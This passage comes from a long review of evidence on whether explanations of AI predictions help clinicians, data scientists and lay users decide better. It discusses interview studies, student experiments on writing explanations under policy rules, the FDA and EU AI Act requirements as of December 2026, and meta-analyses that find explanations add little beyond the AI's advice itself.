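Guidance on what to do differs from an account of how the model reached its result, and a hospital could write such guidance without any explanation method. For example, it could specify which patients the tool was tested on and what to check after an alert. This guidance would not reveal that a model relies on a chest drain, so developers and auditors would still need other tests.

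*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a 2024 synthesis of interview studies and other qualitative research, reports that clinicians consider explanations crucial especially when the AI disagrees with them. Some participants thought it unfair to demand explanations from AI, because doctors can hardly explain their own diagnoses. Clinicians may also ask for explanations that they then don't use. In the intensive care simulation, for example, physicians did not pay more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

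### Conflicting explanations of correct alerts

Disagreement between two explanations seems to bother clinicians less than disagreement with the model. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The interviewees saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs would set off the hospital's usual alarm. For each of two patients, two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the same warning.

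For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's factors matched it. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians were largely untroubled by these conflicts as long as the warning was accurate. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision.

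This attitude makes sense for an alert that only prompts someone to look at a patient, because the examination takes a few minutes and will probably reveal the problem whichever factor the chart lists first. It would make less sense if the system recommended a drug, because treating the wrong cause could do harm. One senior doctor trusted such a tool to suggest whom to see first, but not which drug or dose to give.

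The researchers also chose only cases in which the warning was correct. The interviews therefore don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alarm, when the conflict might be a useful sign that something is wrong. They also don't show that clinicians would weigh two explanations impartially. One doctor preferred a method because its factors fitted what the doctor already believed.

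### Do explanations confirm what a clinician already thinks?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, looked for it with an online questionnaire that recorded how long people took over each decision. This method can detect changes in behaviour that participants might not mention in an interview, but it can't show what they were thinking.

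The 23 healthcare professionals in the study decided whether to admit ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET gave each patient a score from 0 to 3 and recommended discharge for scores below 1. For the first five patients, participants saw only the score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes, and a SHAP chart of the factors behind the current patient's score.

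| Median time per decision | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Participant disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured people who already agreed with the tool, so they decided faster, at the risk of confirmation bias. They also suggest that explanations made people who disagreed think for longer, which might protect against overreliance.

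The results could have simpler causes. The patients with explanations always came second, so participants may have agreed faster because they had got used to the task. The increase from 61 to 84 seconds could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether disagreeing made people slower or taking longer made them more likely to find a reason to disagree. The study didn't record participants' opinions before they saw the recommendation, so it can't show that an explanation confirmed what they already thought.

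The CORONET study provides better evidence that the explanations failed to help people understand the tool's limits. Each half of the study included a case in which CORONET wrongly recommended discharge because it considers only the severity of COVID-19. Without an explanation, 15 of the 23 participants wrongly discharged a patient with complications of chemotherapy. With explanations, 11 wrongly discharged a different patient, who needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. The drop from 15 to 11 might be due to the explanations, the different patients or practice.

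As with the copper operators' missing sensors, the important fact in both cases was not among the model's inputs, so even a perfect SHAP chart would have left out the main reason to overrule the tool.

With explanations, 34% of participants became more satisfied with CORONET and 23% became less satisfied. Asked how well they understood why it sometimes gave wrong recommendations, 57% reported no change and 17% reported understanding less. Before using the tool, 20 of the 23 participants had said they wanted to know which factors contributed to its recommendations, and 22 had wanted to know how uncertain the recommendations were, which CORONET did not show.

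### Data scientists misread the tools too

One response to these findings is to leave explanations to people with technical training. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) examined how well data scientists use two common tools. One was the SHAP software package. The other builds interpretable models that add up a separate curve for each input, which a person can inspect.

The researchers first ran six pilot interviews to identify common problems in data and models. They then watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Evidently, neither technical training nor a model that is readable in principle guarantees a correct reading.

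Data scientists often check a model before anyone else uses it, so their mistakes can affect many people. In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues found that most explanations in deployed systems served machine learning engineers who were debugging a model, and few served the people it affected. An engineer who accepts a reassuring chart without question may release a faulty model to a whole hospital, which could harm more patients than one doctor misreading a chart.

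Explanations may still be uncommon in everyday clinical work. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 11 (27.5%) received explanations from the AI systems they used routinely. The survey is small, but if the figure is typical, many of the opinions in interview studies come from people with little experience of using explanations at work. For example, all 14 of the Australian clinicians saw potential in AI, but none of the decision tools they had used were based on it.

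### Have explanations harmed patients?

None of these interviews and observations could have recorded an injury caused by an explanation, because the ABB operators used a separate system, the cachexia and Zurich tools were still in development, and the other clinicians judged prototypes or invented patients. One cardiologist foresaw the danger of a needless transfusion, but this did not happen to a patient.

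Real cases of harm from explanations would be hard to trace. An investigator would have to show that the model was wrong, that the doctor read the explanation, and that the doctor would have decided differently from the advice alone. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions did much the same damage with and without heatmaps. If one of those cases had occurred in a hospital, even a careful investigation might not have shown whether the heatmap contributed. A lack of reported cases would therefore be poor evidence that explanations are safe.

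Clinicians may also have little reason to report such problems. Those in the Dutch interviews said they had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors when using AI. Hospitals could make investigations easier by storing the model's output, the explanation the doctor saw and the doctor's decision together. Investigators would still have to ask, preferably soon afterwards, what the doctor thought the explanation meant.

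## Experiments with the developers who write explanations

The Zurich doctor who objected that they were not a mathematician was looking at a chart that developers had made for clinicians. Two experiments with graduate students suggest that developers often explain models in ways that don't suit people outside their field, and that written rules do little to prevent this.

### An eye-screening app and six versions of a policy

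In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025), 124 students designed explanations for a hypothetical phone app. The app photographs the retina through a special lens and grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it at mobile clinics and in patients' homes. The students were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had already worked as software engineers or data scientists. The assignment took roughly eight hours, and students could use a ready-made model to leave more time for the explanations.

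According to a companion paper, *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), each student submitted one explanation of the whole system, two explanations of individual diagnoses, and an assessment of how well these complied with one of six randomly assigned policies. All six policies included a short statement based on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It called for plain-language documentation that describes the system, names whoever is responsible for it, and explains its results clearly and accessibly.

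For 67 students, that was the whole policy. The other 57 also got a detailed list, which included these requirements:

- evidence that the model is accurate in its intended use;
- the personal data that mattered for the decision;
- the system's limitations, how people might misuse it, and what the developers have done about this;
- a way to report misuse or harm;
- non-technical language at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14) for untrained users;
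- evidence that the documentation works for its purpose.

The policies also differed in whether they stated a purpose and, if so, whether it was to preserve people's dignity or to enable effective collaboration between humans and AI.

The researchers checked every submission against nine of the requirements and separately judged how well the explanations suited their intended readers. No nurse or patient took part in the scoring. The researchers had interviewed manufacturers, regulators and medical staff about such devices, and acknowledge that this may have made them more critical than ordinary users.

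### What the students wrote

| Requirement | Submissions that met it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the model's accuracy | 82% |
| Explanation of a diagnosis that a machine learning expert could follow | 68% |
| Description of the system and the model's role | 61% |
| Explanations clear and accessible to end users | 2% |

The detailed policy worked best where a student only had to add a fact. Students who received it were more likely to state the system's limitations, what to do about them and how to report harm, though most still left some of this out. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in describing the system (p = 0.014) and the personal data it used (p = 0.046) are less certain, because nine independent tests at the 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the policy has no effect.

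The detailed policy made no detectable difference to clarity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost everyone failed the clarity requirement under every policy, and a pass-or-fail score can't show whether an eighth-grade reading level made the failing explanations slightly clearer.

The stated purpose had even less effect. Students given the collaboration purpose disclosed limitations more often, but Abba Omar and colleagues couldn't guess a student's assigned purpose from the explanations unless the word "dignity" appeared. Almost none of the students named the organisation responsible for the app, although this instruction was in the first sentence of every policy. The app was hypothetical, so they may have had no organisation to name.

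Some explanations were plainly broken. One student explained a diagnosis with the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the photograph, printed as a list of numbers. That row is a tiny part of the image, and in retinal photographs it is often just black border. Mistakes this basic were uncommon.

More often, the software had worked but the explanation would have confused readers. Nearly all submissions (98%) showed the photograph with highlighted pixels or boxes drawn on it, and many didn't explain how to interpret these marks.

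Other students had useful information but didn't turn it into advice. Some included a table showing that the model was less reliable for certain groups of patients, but didn't tell the nurse to take extra care with those groups. Most didn't mention which severity grade the model was least reliable on.

The researchers had hoped the developers would write something much simpler, covering what the grade means, that it might be wrong, and what to do next. An invented example for a patient, with no attribution, would be "The photograph shows signs of moderate eye damage from diabetes. This test is sometimes wrong, so please have an eye doctor examine you." Only three submissions had descriptions that a broad audience could understand. One compared the app to a helpful friend who sorts pictures, which is easy to read, but readers can't tell from that alone whether to see a doctor.

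Most students (81%) said they were writing for medical professionals, and 48% said they were writing for patients. Over half aimed the same explanation at two or more groups. Of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their language was clear and accessible, the researchers agreed with only two. No student reported a readability score, which takes minutes to calculate.

### Stricter enforcement

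In the first experiment, students could ignore the policy without losing marks because they were graded on discussing their compliance rather than on complying. Abba Omar and colleagues later added a second experiment with stronger enforcement, bringing the total to 194 participants, and retitled the paper *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. Formal compliance rose, but the explanations largely remained poorly suited to medical professionals and patients.

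The second experiment took place in a different semester, so students were not randomly assigned to stricter enforcement. The assignment also specified the readers, whereas earlier students had chosen their own. The rise in compliance could therefore come from enforcement, the clearer assignment or differences between the two classes. The lack of improvement in suitability is more informative, because stricter enforcement and specified readers should both have helped.

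The two results are consistent. A grader can check whether a page has a paragraph on limitations, and a student who knows this will write one. It is much harder to check whether a nurse could use that paragraph, and a student can satisfy the grader without knowing this.

### Did the developers fail to imagine their readers?

Abba Omar and colleagues draw on research by Linda Flower and John Hayes, who described writing as managing several goals at once and found that weaker writers set simple goals early and don't revisit them. Many students' explanations read like notes to themselves or to a colleague. The researchers also use the sociologist C. Wright Mills's idea of the "sociological imagination", the ability to connect a person's situation to the institutions around it. The students knew that volunteers would use the app far from a clinic, but very few designed for that setting.

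This account describes the submissions well, but other causes could have produced the same ones.

Training is the most obvious factor. Before the assignment, students had two lectures and a lab session on explanation methods. The lab taught Anchors, a method that looks for parts of an image that are enough on their own to keep the prediction the same, and 63% of students then used it. They may have seen the assignment as an exercise in applying what they had just learned. Nobody had taught them about retinopathy or how clinicians talk to patients. A developer who doesn't know what normally happens after a grade of 3 can't explain it to the patient, even if they imagine that patient vividly.

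Lack of time is a less convincing reason, even though one student complained that engineers should spend more time on systems than on documentation. Most students did work that the policy hadn't requested, including the 79% who reported Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures agreement after allowing for chance, and the 21% who calculated accuracy separately for different groups of patients. They could have written a shorter, better explanation in less time. But eight hours was probably too little to find a nurse to test a draft on.

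The same student said that software experts aren't usually expected to have perfect English or documentation skills. Someone who thinks plain writing is another person's job may picture the reader well and still not try to write plainly.

None of the experiments gave developers contact with users, so they can't show whether developers fail to think about their readers or don't know what those readers need. If students in the second experiment had merely forgotten about their readers, naming the readers should have helped more than it did. It seems likelier that the students didn't know what a nurse or patient needs. A better experiment would randomly assign half of the developers to talk to a nurse before they start.

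Experience in industry suggests that professional developers have this problem as well as students. The ABB dashboard and the Zurich chart came from professional teams that worked with operators and clinicians, but their early versions still confused people. The teams discovered these mistakes through their contact with users.

The students also worked alone, whereas a medical device company has designers, technical writers and regulatory staff who could improve a developer's draft. Developers in late 2026 can also have a language model rewrite a page at an eighth-grade level in seconds. This would probably improve the wording but not the choice of content, such as the decision to include Cohen's kappa.

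### What the rules demand

Real rules on explanation resemble the policies in these experiments more than one might hope. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who the explanation is for | Must anyone test that it is understood? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Clinicians | No binding duty | Final, January 2026 |
| FDA transparency principles | Users, patients, administrators, insurers | No | Voluntary |
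| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Not expressly | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | No | Formally applies since August 2026 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | People subject to an automated decision | Not expressly | Applies since 2018 |

#### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but an explanation can help some software stay outside that regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a law that exempts software meeting four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely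 primarily on the software.

Most of the medical systems in the experiments above would fail the first condition, because they analyse images. Neither a heatmap nor a perfect text explanation would exempt them. Software that advises patients is also a device. So is software for urgent decisions, because the FDA sensibly doubts that a clinician would have time to review the basis for its advice.

The agency recommends a plain-language description for software that might qualify. It should explain how the makers developed and validated the algorithm, in enough detail for the intended clinician to understand the basis of the software's recommendation. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the software should also show relevant patient information and identify what is unknown. The legal condition concerns what the software is intended to enable, and doesn't require proof that clinicians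 review the basis or that doing so helps them catch more errors. The guidance isn't binding, and companies may use other approaches that meet the condition.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the agency's Canadian and British counterparts, defines the audience most broadly, from clinicians to insurers. It recommends fitting the level of detail to the reader. It also says makers should share how a device reaches its output when this information is "available and easily understood", which gives the maker of an opaque model a lot of discretion. The regulators suggest that involving users throughout design can help validate transparency, but they present all of this as considerations rather than duties.

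The FDA has come closer to asking for tests in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which has an appendix on evaluating usability. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA warns in the draft that AI devices may bring "distinct information comprehension risks" that other devices lack. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority publications.

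#### The EU AI Act

Article 13 contains the duty, mentioned in the first section, to make the output of high-risk systems interpretable. It serves deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals and banks. Deployers must also receive instructions they can understand. The article provides nothing directly to patients or loan applicants.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires makers to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 13. The Act doesn't say that the test has to involve users, so a developer's own opinion might be enough, though a strict regulator could read Article 9 as a duty to check that users can interpret the output. Technical standards could settle this, but they were still unpublished as of July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

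The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, postponed Article 13. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission may limit the duty for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, and the requirements for machinery will move into machinery law. Systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a private lender that keeps an old model unchanged may never have to comply. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

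Some of the tools in earlier sections would probably not be covered at all. The amendment clarifies that quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function, and inspecting circuit boards for ordinary defects would seem to be quality control of that kind. The Act also excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is different from explaining the model's calculations, so a bank could meet this duty without SHAP.

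The amendment did not change Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so probably no one can rely on the right before December 2027.

#### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to receive, in clear and plain language, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This right generally covers decisions that are made without real human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. It normally doesn't apply when a doctor considers an AI's advice and then decides. The European Union did not change this right when it amended the AI Act.

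Overreliance on a credit score can bring the company that produces it under EU rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, described in the first section, set a standard for what a company must tell the person affected.

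However, the GDPR doesn't expressly require companies to test an explanation on anyone. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities suggest user panels and readability tests for companies that are unsure whether people will understand their information. The students' confidence in their own writing suggests that companies may often be too sure of their explanations to test them.

### Requiring an explanation without evidence of its effect

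Rules like these can probably get developers to include certain facts in their explanations. The detailed policy made students more likely to disclose limitations and a way to report harm, and stricter enforcement seems to have raised compliance further. Hospital buyers and auditors can use these facts even if most patients never read them. But the experiments give little reason to expect these rules to produce explanations that a nurse or patient can use.

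The detailed policy required evidence that the documentation was effective, but the students mostly responded by pointing to the documentation itself. A rule requiring evidence that explanations work would have to specify what counts as evidence, and someone other than the explanation's author would have to judge it.

The right test depends on what the explanation is for. The maker of the eye app could ask 30 nurses to decide which of 20 patients to refer, with and without the explanation, and include several wrong grades. This test would quickly reveal an explanation that nobody could read, though it would be too small to detect a modest benefit. Asking the nurses only whether they understood the explanation would not be enough, since clinicians missed a model's bias even when heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray. For rejected loan applicants, a better test would be whether they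 can find an error planted in their data and contest the decision.

Tests like these cost money, and a small company might reasonably object to running one for every minor update. Regulators could require them only when a safety claim depends on the explanations. If a company argues that doctors will catch its model's mistakes because they can see the model's explanations, it should have to show that doctors do catch them.

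## What systematic reviews and critiques of the field conclude

Adding an explanation to an AI's advice improves people's decisions very little on average. Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* and found a gain so small that the true effect may be zero. Reviews of clinicians' opinions of explanations look more favourable, because people can like or trust an explanation that doesn't help them decide.

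### Trust in the AI

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five and did not change it significantly in three. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust, depending on the explanation.

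Clear, short explanations that were relevant to clinical work tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could undermine it. In one of the ten studies, physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs sometimes skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, didn't want the delay or found them redundant. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm a first impression.

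The five positive results are weak evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies, and one of the five did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Another, a survey of 295 physicians, found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more willing to trust and use it. But both measures are opinions, and a physician who already likes a system may rate it highly on both.

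Trust was also a poor guide to performance. In one study that found no change in trust, doctors without specialist training in radiology read X-rays more accurately when the advice came with annotations. In another, clinicians accepted more recommendations when they saw explanations but were no better at spotting the wrong ones. Measuring only trust would have missed the benefit in the first study and the danger in the second. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Kim and colleagues' review of 73 papers, which is that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related but can't be substituted for one another.

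Newer studies of trust are less favourable to explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered research up to May 2025 and excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants. Ten of the included studies measured how explanations affected attitudes to the AI. Trust or a related attitude rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in three. In two of the three studies where it fell, the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is when a good explanation ought to lower trust.

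### How many studies measured decisions

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare studies, which averaged 34.5 participants each. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. In 75 studies, participants had formal medical training. Only three studies tested explanations on people who had lived with the relevant health condition, and only four explicitly compared explanation methods.

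*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts what researchers measured in 51 studies of clinicians. Researchers explicitly measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy in 34 of the studies. Only six studies tested safety, meaning whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
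|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate what explanations achieved, because some of these studies compared explained advice with no AI. One is the study of neurosurgeons described earlier, in which the AI's predictions alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

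Jackson and colleagues report less favourable results. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured it, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review required at least 30 participants per study, which may explain part of the contrast, since about two-thirds of the imaging studies had ten clinicians or fewer. But it also covered other kinds of medical decision, so sample size probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

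Both positive safety results came from systems that researchers designed to counter overreliance. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it misclassified. Jackson and colleagues likewise found three studies in which explanations were more likely to lower clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong.

Counts like these give a study of ten doctors the same weight as a study of two hundred. They also record "no effect" when a study was too small to detect one. A meta-analysis avoids both problems by combining the measured effects and giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

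### The pooled effect of an explanation

To combine experiments that used different tasks, researchers convert each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

For example, suppose people who see only an AI's advice get 75% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An SMD of 0.1 would mean that adding explanations raises the average to 76%. By convention, even an SMD of 0.2 is considered a small effect.

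In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made the first such estimate, using nine articles, while Haag had 27.

| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues: SMD (95% interval) | Haag: SMD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

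People clearly did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but nearly all of the benefit came from the advice. Haag's estimate of the explanations' own effect, based on 7,706 participants, only just excludes zero.

Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. In the example above, an effect of 0.07 would be less than one percentage point.

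The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these gaps could easily be due to chance. The comparison did not include text explanations, which the experiments with clinicians and lay people suggest are unusually persuasive.

Even when the average effect is this close to zero, explanations may be making people noticeably worse at rejecting bad advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and explanations lead people to accept 3 percentage points more of its right advice and 8 points more of its wrong advice. Overall accuracy on yes-or-no decisions would rise by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is an SMD of 0.08, close to what Haag found. A harmless improvement of the same size would produce the same SMD.

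*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than the person alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations and those without. This comparison is indirect, because the two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

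Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than explanations did. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. They suggest that the field should spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

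### Validation, simple models or certification

Some critics had reached a similar conclusion before most of this evidence existed. In 2021 Oakden-Rayner, Beam and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was later a senior researcher on the skin disease study described earlier, argued that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about a single prediction. They wanted hospitals to rely instead on thorough validation, testing a model's performance on many different patients.

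The pooled results support the critics' doubts about explanations, but they don't show that validation protects patients better, because none of the meta-analyses compared validation with explanations. The earlier example of Jabbour's age-biased pneumonia model suggests that validation sometimes would. Checking the model's accuracy by age group would have revealed the fault quickly, while heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from it.

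Even if validation shows that a model is right for 95% of patients, a doctor still doesn't know which patients it is wrong about. An explanation could in principle help identify them, but the few safety tests give little reason to think that ordinary explanations do.

In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues for using interpretable models from the start in high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful quantities. In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

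The meta-analyses barely test this proposal. Most of the studies Haag pooled used post-hoc methods, so Haag could not compare these methods with interpretable models, and only four of the 51 imaging studies used a model with built-in explanations. Part of Rudin's case needs no experiment, because a nurse who traces a prediction through a small decision tree is following the real calculation. But the nurse may not make better decisions as a result. The data scientists described in an earlier section misread the charts of a model even though it was interpretable.

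Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that explaining black boxes to end users can't work in principle, because a faithful account of a complex model would be too complicated for a doctor to follow, and simplifying it enough would make it unfaithful. They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it works, because clinical testing showed that it was effective. They propose that experts in each field check AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify them. Research into how models work would continue, but nobody would present its results to users as reasons for a diagnosis.

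The paper has more than 40 authors, including Ghassemi, as well as Haufe and Karimi, whose work on suppressor variables and counterfactuals appeared earlier. The paper therefore does not independently confirm their views.

Its dilemma also seems too strict, because an explanation can be useful without describing the whole model. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps helped factory workers just by showing where a circuit board looked wrong.

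Afroogh and colleagues also claim that explanations can backfire, but the evidence is mixed. They cite the fall in accuracy among Jabbour's clinicians who saw a biased model with heatmaps, but accuracy fell at least as much when the biased model was shown without them. Haag's average effect is slightly positive, which is evidence against the claim that explanations generally make decisions worse. The evidence better supports the complaint that explanations add little overall and sometimes make wrong advice more persuasive.

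Drug trials measure what happens to patients, not just what a drug does in a test tube. The comparison with paracetamol therefore also implies that a certifier would need to test an AI together with the clinicians who use it and any explanations they see.

### The case for keeping explanations

Even Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation methods help developers debug their models. The pooled results don't count against this use, because Haag excluded explanations meant for diagnosing model faults. Tests on data are more relevant, and they showed that heatmaps gave limited help in finding a shortcut that nobody suspected. Developers have good reason to keep these tools, but their value for debugging doesn't justify showing doctors the same heatmaps.

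A different defence of explanations is that some people are owed reasons. Someone refused a loan has a claim to know why, whether or not the explanation makes anybody's decision more accurate, so a pooled effect near zero does not rebut this defence. The explanation should instead be judged by whether it is true and whether the person can use it to contest the decision. Post-hoc methods can give false reasons. Afroogh and colleagues note that when inputs are correlated, an explanation can make a model appear to depend on race when it depends on age. Rudin's argument is strongest here, since a lender with an interpretable model can give the actual reason.

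Defenders can also say that researchers have mostly tested poor explanations, or tested good ones badly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

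Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people using AI with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better:

- With explanations but no feedback, people using AI did worse, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48).
- With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

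Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, which suggests that people need both. But none of these studies assigned feedback at random, so the tasks that came with feedback may have suited people better. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback deliberately. They also point out that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable, as it often is in hospitals. Even immediate feedback did not correct the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues.

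Haag offers another version of the defence, based on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information is presented in a form that suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone explore how to change a result but only slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. This is plausible and would explain why no type of explanation did better than the others. However, the meta-analysis did not measure fit, so it can't confirm the idea.

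Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in another study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so some explanations may help a great deal and others may do real damage. Haag's larger collection is less encouraging for defenders of explanations. Chance could not account for about half of the variation between its results, but removing five of the 68 comparisons cut that share to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Most of the explanations tested so far therefore seem to have much the same tiny effect, and if much better designs exist, few of these studies tested them.

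### Mixed tasks, small samples and missing studies

The pooled averages come from tasks that have little in common. Participants in the studies collected by Schemmer and colleagues judged dog breeds, beer reviews, the fat content of food and whether a defendant would reoffend. One of the nine articles concerned a medical condition, diabetes, and none was set in a factory. None of the three meta-analyses gives a separate figure for industrial workers or fraud analysts, so the evidence about those users comes from the few experiments described earlier.

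Haag also excluded experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. That is sensible, but it rules out designs like those of Kayser and Nagendran, which researchers often choose when doctors are hard to recruit. The analysis covers only decisions that are either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to choosing a drug dose.

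Single studies are far too small to reliably detect an SMD of 0.09. An experiment that compares two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Experiments in which everyone works under both conditions need fewer people, but still many more than the ten clinicians in a typical imaging study. If a small study does report a statistically significant effect, it has probably overestimated the size of that effect.

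Journals may also prefer positive results. Neither Haag nor Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this, but the usual test only detects small studies with suspiciously large effects, so it can miss other kinds of selection. Haag also had to drop eight reports whose authors did not supply the necessary figures. If unpublished studies are less favourable than published ones, the true effect of explanations is smaller still.

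Not every new review is independent confirmation, because some reuse earlier data. Haag reused summary figures from Schemmer and colleagues for some of the articles both reviews covered, and Berger and colleagues reanalysed a collection that others had assembled.

Hardly any of the research took place where people use these systems. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, two were in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers had made up the AI's advice. The imaging review found only one study that put explanations into a live clinical workflow. The 45 emergency physicians in that study received an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps as they worked, and did not change their diagnoses.

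## Trials of remedies, including explanations designed for their audience

Many of the explanations in earlier experiments were the standard output of a method such as SHAP or Grad-CAM, much the same for every reader. An obvious remedy is to design the explanation for a particular user. Trials of explanations designed for a role have mostly recorded what users liked or understood, not whether they made better decisions. There is more evidence about how decisions are affected by remedies that leave the explanation unchanged, such as telling users how often the AI has been right in similar cases, or making them decide before they see its advice.

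### A procedure for designing an explanation

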